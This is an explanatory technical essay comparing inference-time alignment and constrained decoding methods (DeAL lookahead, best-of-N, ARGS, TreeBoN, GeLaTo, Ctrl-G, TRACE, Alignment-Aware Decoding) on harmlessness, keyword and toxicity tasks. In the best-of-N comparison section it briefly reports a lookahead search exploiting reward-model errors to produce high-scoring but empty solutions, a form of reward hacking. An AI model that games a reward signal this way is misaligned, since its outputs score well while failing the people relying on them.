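Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judged whether each answer was harmless. The human evaluation tested only this judge and did not compare the decoding methods. Three annotators labeled each of 200 answers, and all three agreed on 46% of them. One of the researchers then relabeled the 134 answers on which any annotator or the judge disagreed. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 94% against the final labels.

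The harmlessness figures also don't measure whether the answers were useful. In one example from the paper, a user asks where to dump toxic waste and lists electronics, drugs and dead bodies. With greedy decoding, Bloomz answered "Yes, that's right." With full lookahead, it told the user to call city hall. With speculative lookahead, it answered "No, I'm not," which is harmless but makes no sense. Nakshatri and colleagues acknowledge that the Bloomz answers were generally poor.

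### Speed counted in calls

The speeds in the table are calculated from model call counts, and only the relative time of a draft call comes from measured generation speeds. The count also appears to treat parallel calls as sequential. With k = 3 and d = 3, a token takes at most 1 + 9 = 10 calls, and with d = 5 at most 16. The reported figures of about 9 and 14 to 15 are just below these limits, as expected if some lookaheads ended early. Beam search with three prefixes is likewise counted as taking almost three times as long as greedy decoding.

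If the three lookaheads ran in parallel, full lookahead would take at most six sequential steps per token on the harmlessness task. The speedup would then shrink from twelvefold to about fivefold for OPT, and from 2.96 to about 1.3 for Qwen on keywords. Both speedups would be somewhat higher if speculative lookahead also ran its searches in parallel. Call counts measure total work reasonably well, but they probably overstate how much sooner a single user would get an answer.

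The calculation also omits the running time of the reward function, which Nakshatri and colleagues found negligible compared with that of the language models. They note that a slower reward function would slow every method that uses lookahead. The large and draft models must also share a vocabulary, and setting the thresholds requires validation data for each new task.

Plain speculative decoding is faster than greedy decoding. By the same formula, it needed about 0.46 large-model calls per token with OPT-13B on the harmlessness validation set. Speculative lookahead needed 1.21 on the test set, so the steering itself multiplied the number of calls by about 2.6.

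### Lookahead and best-of-N at equal compute

A lookahead search should also beat best-of-N at the same compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on competition mathematics, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. The searches added one solution step at a time instead of one token, and a process reward model scored the steps. Beam search kept the steps with the highest scores. Lookahead search first continued each step greedily for one or three more steps, then used the score at the end of that continuation.

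With three steps of lookahead, each solution takes as much compute as four ordinary ones, so the compute for 256 ordinary solutions is enough for a lookahead search with only 64. In experiments that gave each method the same compute, lookahead search generally did worse than both best-of-N and plain beam search. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small compute budgets but often did worse at large ones.

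Snell and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result. The lookaheads took compute that could have been used to generate more solutions, and the stronger search exploited errors in the reward model. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, while others stopped after one or two steps.

The result may not carry over to harmlessness or keywords. Snell and colleagues trained their reward model to predict, from an unfinished solution, how likely the language model was to reach the right answer, so lookahead had less to add than it does for DeAL's reward models, which were trained only on complete answers. But their lookahead multiplied the computation by at most four, while DeAL's can multiply it by hundreds, so DeAL's would have to help far more to justify the extra computation.

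The benefit of search also depends on how hard the problem is. Snell and colleagues sorted problems into five levels by how often the language model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest, no method made much progress. Search was most useful where the model could produce good answers but rarely did, which may also be true of MPT's ten-word summaries.

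Nakshatri and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, but their sampling results allow a rough comparison for keywords. A single random sample from OPT-13B, drawn from a narrow set of likely tokens, contained all the keywords 54.3% of the time. Two independent samples would include one with all the keywords for at most 79% of items. Speculative lookahead reached 79.8% on a budget of about one and a half greedy answers, so it probably beats best-of-N at that budget. Full lookahead reached 93.1% on a budget of more than eight greedy answers. Eight samples could in principle reach nearly 100%, so best-of-N might well have done better at that budget. These best-of-N figures are upper bounds, as with the ten-word summaries.

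Search can beat best-of-N at equal compute on alignment tasks too, though the clearest example doesn't use lookahead. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts several answers, drops the weak ones early and branches from the strong ones. With the same compute, it won about 60% of comparisons against best-of-N on most datasets and 65% on one. With 6.3% of the compute, it still won 55%. The method needs a score that works for unfinished answers, and Qiu and colleagues found ordinary reward models unreliable for this.

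## Estimating the future without generating it

A score that works on unfinished text, like TreeBoN's, lets a search avoid most of the computation that lookaheads require. The simplest option is to score the prefix with an ordinary reward model. Other methods calculate exact probabilities for the future text under a much simpler language model, or train a model beforehand to predict how a text will turn out.

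### Rewards for unfinished text

*ARGS*, short for alignment as reward-guided search, appends each of the k most likely tokens to the prefix and passes the result straight to a reward model. In effect, it uses DeAL's rule with a lookahead of zero tokens:

f(candidate) = log p(candidate) + w × r(prefix and candidate)

For each token it keeps, ARGS calls the language model once and the reward model k times, and both models can reuse computation from earlier tokens. ARGS remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, runs it with k = 25.

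In the main ARGS experiment, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters answered prompts from HH-RLHF, with k = 10 and w = 1.5. The finished answers scored 19.56% higher on average than greedy ones under the same reward model that guided the search. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer better or tied in 64.33% of comparisons.

Raising w increased the average reward up to a point and then lowered it. The same reward model guided the search and graded the results, so reward hacking can't explain the decline. The prefix scores must have led the search away from finished texts that the reward model would have rated higher. The paper suggests that a large w favors short-term reward.

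Qiu and colleagues tested whether a fragment's reward predicts the full answer's reward. They took answers to one prompt, cut each at a third of its length, and plotted the fragment's reward against the full answer's. They found "barely any correlation". Cutting where the model was very unsure of the next token, which is often the end of a complete phrase, helped only slightly. They give no coefficient in the text, and they used only one prompt, so it's unclear how general the result is.

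Their other examples suggest why the rewards of unfinished answers mislead. In an answer about estimating variance, the reward fell by 6.13 after a sentence introducing a formula, then rose by 4.12 when the explanation of the symbols began. A search that pruned after the introductory sentence could have dropped the answer just before it improved. When Qiu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to prune their tree, the search won only 50.5% to 53.0% of comparisons with best-of-N.

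Two earlier methods, speculative rejection and cascade reward sampling, rely on the assumption that fragments with high rewards tend to become answers with high rewards. Speculative rejection reportedly saves compute with little loss of reward, which is some evidence for this assumption. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison at similar compute, however, both methods won about half the time against best-of-N, a result that is hard to distinguish from random pruning.

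ARGS itself provides better evidence that the scores of prefixes carry information, since the reward of its finished answers could hardly have risen otherwise. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' result, because they compared fragments of separate answers, while ARGS compares prefixes that differ in one token. The reward model probably doesn't explain the difference, since they appear to have used the one released with ARGS. Training the scorer on fragments also helps, as Harary and colleagues showed with an entailment model for summaries.

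*Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2024) estimates whether the text being generated will satisfy a constraint stated in words. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) group this method with others that look a limited number of tokens ahead. They warn that estimates from sampled futures can vary widely when the desired attribute is rare.

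### An exact calculation in a simpler model

For a required keyword, the ideal correction multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the keyword will appear if the model samples the rest of the text. There are far too many possible continuations to calculate that chance exactly.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced GeLaTo, which calculates this chance in a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead:

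p(candidate | constraint) ∝ p_LM(candidate) × p_HMM(constraint met | prefix and candidate)

Taking the logarithm of this gives the usual sum of a log-probability and a heuristic, with the heuristic weighted by 1. The heuristic covers all continuations rather than only the best one, as sampling requires.

An HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at each position. The probabilities of the current token and the next state depend only on the current state. To fit the HMM, Zhang and colleagues sampled texts from GPT-2 and adjusted the HMM to give them high probability. Their HMM had 4,096 hidden states, and they trained it for 40 rounds with 200,000 new samples each.

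A model with two states is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the states are "warm" and "cold". The model never produces "snow" in the warm state and produces it with probability 0.2 in the cold state. Before each token, it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Let W(n) and C(n) be the chances that "snow" appears in the next n tokens, starting from warm and cold:

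W(n) = 0.9 × W(n−1) + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × C(n−1))

C(n) = 0.1 × W(n−1) + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × C(n−1))

With no tokens left, both chances are zero. With one left, W(1) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and C(1) = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With two left, W(2) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.052. The program uses dynamic programming, computing each row of the table from only the row before it, so it never lists the continuations.

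After the earlier prefix "I drive my car during the", "summer" has probability 0.4 and "winter" 0.2. Suppose "summer" puts the HMM in the warm state and "winter" in the cold one. The last column shows how often a sampler choosing between these two words would pick "winter".

| Tokens left | Chance of "snow" after "summer" | Chance of "snow" after "winter" | Picks "winter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 82% |
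| 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 47% |

Without the constraint, the sampler would pick "winter" a third of the time. The correction is mild while "snow" still has many chances to appear and becomes strong near the end. A*esque's term does not depend on how many tokens remain beyond its lookahead. In a real HMM, a token rarely identifies the state with certainty, so the program computes the probability of each state and uses those probabilities to weight its average of the table's entries.

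### Several keywords and length limits

With several keywords, GeLaTo's table needs a separate entry for each set of keywords still missing, so each added keyword can double the computation. GeLaTo also handles only keyword constraints.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which extends the method to any constraint that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed number of states. For the phrase "gets cold", three states are enough: no progress, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. For a limit of ten words, twelve states can count from zero to ten and record a violation. Standard procedures combine automata with "and", "or" and "not", so one automaton can require a phrase and limit the length.

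For each position, Ctrl-G's table has an entry for every pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. Generation time grows with n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens generated, m the number of transitions in the automaton, and h the number of hidden states. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to pushdown automata, which use a stack as memory to follow nested structures such as matched brackets.

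### What the calculation guarantees

If no continuation can satisfy the constraint after a candidate, the HMM assigns success a probability of zero and the decoder never picks that candidate. Every finished text therefore meets the constraint, provided that some text within the maximum length can. A*esque and DeAL do not guarantee this.

The guarantee doesn't cover quality. Token-by-token blocking provides the same guarantee but produces the poor results described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues required a sentence to end in "in the park", a tool that only blocks tokens attached the phrase to an incoherent fragment. Ctrl-G, which assigns higher probability to words that lead naturally to the ending, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

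If the HMM's chance of success always equaled the language model's, this procedure would also remove the distortion seen in the two-letter example. In practice, the HMM's chance is only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues found that GeLaTo's BLEU scores rose as the HMM matched GPT-2 more closely.

### Comparison with A*esque on CommonGen

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G used the same benchmark and the same size of GPT-2 as A*esque. The table gives test results, with soft coverage. CIDEr, like BLEU and ROUGE-L, measures overlap with human-written sentences.

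| Training and method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without keywords: A*esque | 28.6 | 44.3 | 15.6 | 97.1 |
| Without keywords: GeLaTo | 29.0 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Without keywords: Ctrl-G | 31.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 100 |
| With keywords: A*esque | 28.2 | 43.6 | 15.2 | 97.8 |
| With keywords: GeLaTo | 34.1 | 45.9 | 17.5 | 100 |

When training included the keywords, GeLaTo's sentences were clearly closer to the human ones. Without the keywords, the two methods were about equal in quality, although Zhang and colleagues claim a large margin in both settings. GeLaTo also had an advantage in the second setting, because its GPT-2 had trained on CommonGen's sentences without their keyword lists, whereas Lu and colleagues used an untuned model. Ctrl-G later improved on both methods.

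GeLaTo uses a different formula for the model trained with keywords, because that model already accounts for them and multiplying by the chance of success would count them twice. GeLaTo blends that model's next-token probabilities with the HMM's, both conditioned on the keywords, giving the HMM a weight of 0.3. Results stayed good for weights from 0.1 to 0.8.

With five keywords, GeLaTo's exact calculation was faster than A*esque's lookahead without keyword training, but slower with it. Without the training, A*esque took 614 seconds per sentence, while GeLaTo took 39 seconds with 16 prefixes on the beam and 143 seconds with 128 prefixes. With the training, A*esque took 11 seconds, while GeLaTo took 42 seconds with 16 prefixes and 128 seconds with 128 prefixes. Much of GeLaTo's time went on the wide beam, since GPT-2 alone took 29 seconds with 16 prefixes.

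Ctrl-G also worked on a larger model, the seven-billion-parameter Tulu 2. People judged the story insertions and continuations it produced under keyword and length constraints. The share rated both fluent and correct was more than 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. The quality of GPT-4's output fell as the constraints became more complex. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap to a current model may be much smaller.

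### From keywords to toxicity

A finite automaton can't define toxicity. TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, keeps the HMM and replaces the automaton with a very simple classifier. Each token in the vocabulary has a weight between 0 and 1, and the classifier multiplies the weights of all tokens in a text:

P(text is nontoxic) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

If most words have a weight of 1 and an insult has 0.5, a text with two insults scores 0.25. Because the score is a product, the program can calculate its average over all the HMM's possible futures by working backward, as in the "snow" example. Suppose the average token weight is 0.99 in a calm hidden state and 0.90 in an angry one. If the HMM stays in the same state for 20 tokens, the expected scores are about 0.82 and 0.12. A candidate that leads to the calm state then scores almost seven times as high as an equally likely one that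 leads to the angry state, even if neither contains an insult.

To set the weights, Weng and colleagues score whole texts with an existing classifier and fit the sum of the log-weights to the logarithm of each score. Using logarithms makes errors on very toxic texts count for more, which helps when such texts are rare. The HMM needs no retraining for a new attribute, and the program can calculate the table of futures once and reuse it for every prompt.

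Weng and colleagues report that TRACE reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B, both small models, better than reinforcement learning, trained guides and sampling methods did. TRACE added about 10% to the time per token. They also adapted it to the styles of 76 characters, using a few hundred examples and about three seconds of training for each. To control two attributes at once, such as political and nontoxic, TRACE multiplies their expected scores.

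The calculation is exact only for the HMM and this classifier. A product of word weights ignores word order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that word weights can't fully capture real attributes, but they found that the method still beat guides with neural classifiers. The method also can't guarantee that the text avoids a word, because a low weight only makes the word unlikely.

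### Training a value function

A value function predicts the final reward from a prefix. To train one, developers have the language model write many answers, score each finished answer with a reward model, and train a network to predict that score from the answer's prefixes. If answers that begin "You can" score −1 on average, the network should learn to output about −1 for that opening. The network estimates the average reward across possible continuations, whereas a greedy lookahead examines only one continuation. Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, both from 2024, use value functions to choose tokens, according to Qiu and colleagues.

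This moves most of the computation into training, but the training examples limit how accurate the estimate can be. The network has to learn implicitly what the language model is likely to write next, and its training data contains few successes if the desired outcome is rare. FUDGE and NADO both train a guide to predict whether a prefix will meet the constraint. On CommonGen, FUDGE included every keyword in 47.0% of sentences and NADO in 88.8%, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. NADO needs retraining for a new type of constraint, such as ten keywords instead of five.

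### The signal in a preference-tuned model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The training compares the tuned model's probabilities with those of a reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning. If the tuning works perfectly, an answer's reward can be read off from the two:

r(answer) = β × log (p_tuned(answer) / p_reference(answer)) + a constant for the prompt

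β is a setting that keeps the tuned model near the reference. Like a log-probability, the log-ratio splits into one term per token. In theory, each term equals the change in the value function that the token brings about. A positive term means that the token improves the prospects of the answer.

TreeBoN prunes with this signal. With answers of up to 192 and 384 tokens, it won about 62% to 64% of comparisons against best-of-N, but only about half when an ordinary reward model did the pruning. The reference model is essential, because pruning by the tuned model's log-probability alone won only 22%. At 768 tokens, TreeBoN's win rate fell to 51% with one tuned model and 58% with another.

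Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use the ratio to choose every token. At each step, they discard tokens whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's, and take the remaining token with the highest ratio. Here are invented probabilities for the first word of an answer to "How can I buy stolen goods?":

| Token | Reference model | Tuned model | Ratio |
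|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Buying | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Alas | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 40 |

Greedy decoding from the tuned model would still choose "You", because the tuned model inherits a bias toward that token from the reference model. Alignment-Aware Decoding chooses "It", but without the filter it would choose "Alas", because a tiny increase in a very rare token's probability produces a huge ratio.

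### How it compares with best-of-N

Alignment-Aware Decoding calls two models of the same size for each token, so it takes about as much compute as best-of-2. Berdoz and colleagues compared the two methods on six preference datasets with Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Both had access to only a tenth of the preference data, and a stronger reward model scored the answers. Alignment-Aware Decoding won between 59% and 95% of the comparisons, with the smallest leads on HH-RLHF.

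Best-of-N was also tested with larger N on three of the datasets. On Skywork, it caught up at N = 4, with about twice the compute. On Argilla and Nectar, it still hadn't caught up at N = 50, even when it selected answers with the same reward model that graded them.

With GPT-4 as judge, the results were less uniform. On the smallest Qwen model tuned on Nectar, Alignment-Aware Decoding won only 48% of comparisons with best-of-2 and 44% with greedy decoding. In a human evaluation using the three-billion-parameter Llama, raters preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to best-of-2 in 73.5% of judgments, but to greedy decoding from the tuned model in only 58.7%. If the 502 judgments were spread evenly over the four baselines, the margin of error would be about nine points, so the lead over greedy decoding could be due to chance.

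The method works only for preferences already in the tuned model, and it needs access to both that model and the reference model. Berdoz and colleagues found mixed results with models trained by PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, because PPO doesn't preserve the same relation between the two models.

### When a generated lookahead is still the better choice

The estimates differ in what they need beforehand as much as in speed:

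| Estimate | Main source of error | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on the prefix (ARGS) | fragments get unreliable scores | none | k reward-model calls per token |
| HMM and automaton (GeLaTo, Ctrl-G) | HMM imitates the language model imperfectly | constraint met whenever possible | one HMM per language model, then a calculation per token |
| HMM and word weights (TRACE) | as above, and word order doesn't count | none | a small classifier per attribute, then about 10% more time |
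| Value function | gaps in the training examples | none | new training per reward, then a prediction per candidate |
| Tuned-to-reference ratio | flaws in the preference tuning | none | preference tuning, then two model calls per token |
| Generated lookahead | one continuation stands for all | outcome no worse than greedy, with one path and full greedy lookaheads | up to k × d extra tokens per token |

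For a keyword or a length limit, Ctrl-G is the natural choice if there is enough text to generate to justify its setup. Training GeLaTo's HMM took 8 million samples of up to 32 tokens each, or at most 256 million tokens. At the earlier figure of 1,050 extra tokens per 15-token sentence, lookahead search would generate that many extra tokens over about 240,000 sentences. Lookaheads are therefore the better choice for a few hundred sentences, unless a suitable HMM already exists.

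Lookahead also suits a new reward with no training data. Suppose an office has a program that checks finished letters against a new rule. A search can use the program immediately, because each full lookahead produces a finished letter. TRACE and a value function would first need many scored sample letters, and the tuned-to-reference ratio would need preference tuning for the rule. The office would have to repeat that work each time the rule changed.

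Some rewards depend on context that a simple model can't represent. For example, whether a summary is faithful depends on the article, and a model with a few thousand hidden states can't hold the article's facts. The language model, by contrast, generates lookaheads with the article in its context. Each scored lookahead pairs a prefix with a final reward, so a search that stored these pairs could gradually collect training data for a value function that would replace the lookaheads.
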